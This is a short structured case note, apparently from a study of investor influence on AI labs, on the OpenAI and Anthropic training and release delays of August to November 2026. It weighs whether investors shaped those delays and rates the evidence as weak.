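**The slowdowns of August to November 2026**

- **Decision:** OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training in the summer. OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September, and Anthropic put off training its next model from November to January.
- **What the actor wanted:** Investors wanted growth and successful share listings. They disagreed about whether a slower pace would help or harm them.
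- **Lever:** Money for future growth and the price of the shares. Anthropic's shareholders can't outvote its founders.
- **Direction:** No clear effect on safety. The delays gave the developers more time for safety work, but nothing public shows that investors lengthened or shortened them.
- **Likely outcome without it:** Both developers would probably have made much the same decisions. Anthropic might have announced its training delay earlier if it had not been selling shares.
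- **Strength of evidence:** Weak for influence in either direction. The case for it rests on timing and on what investors had to gain or lose.
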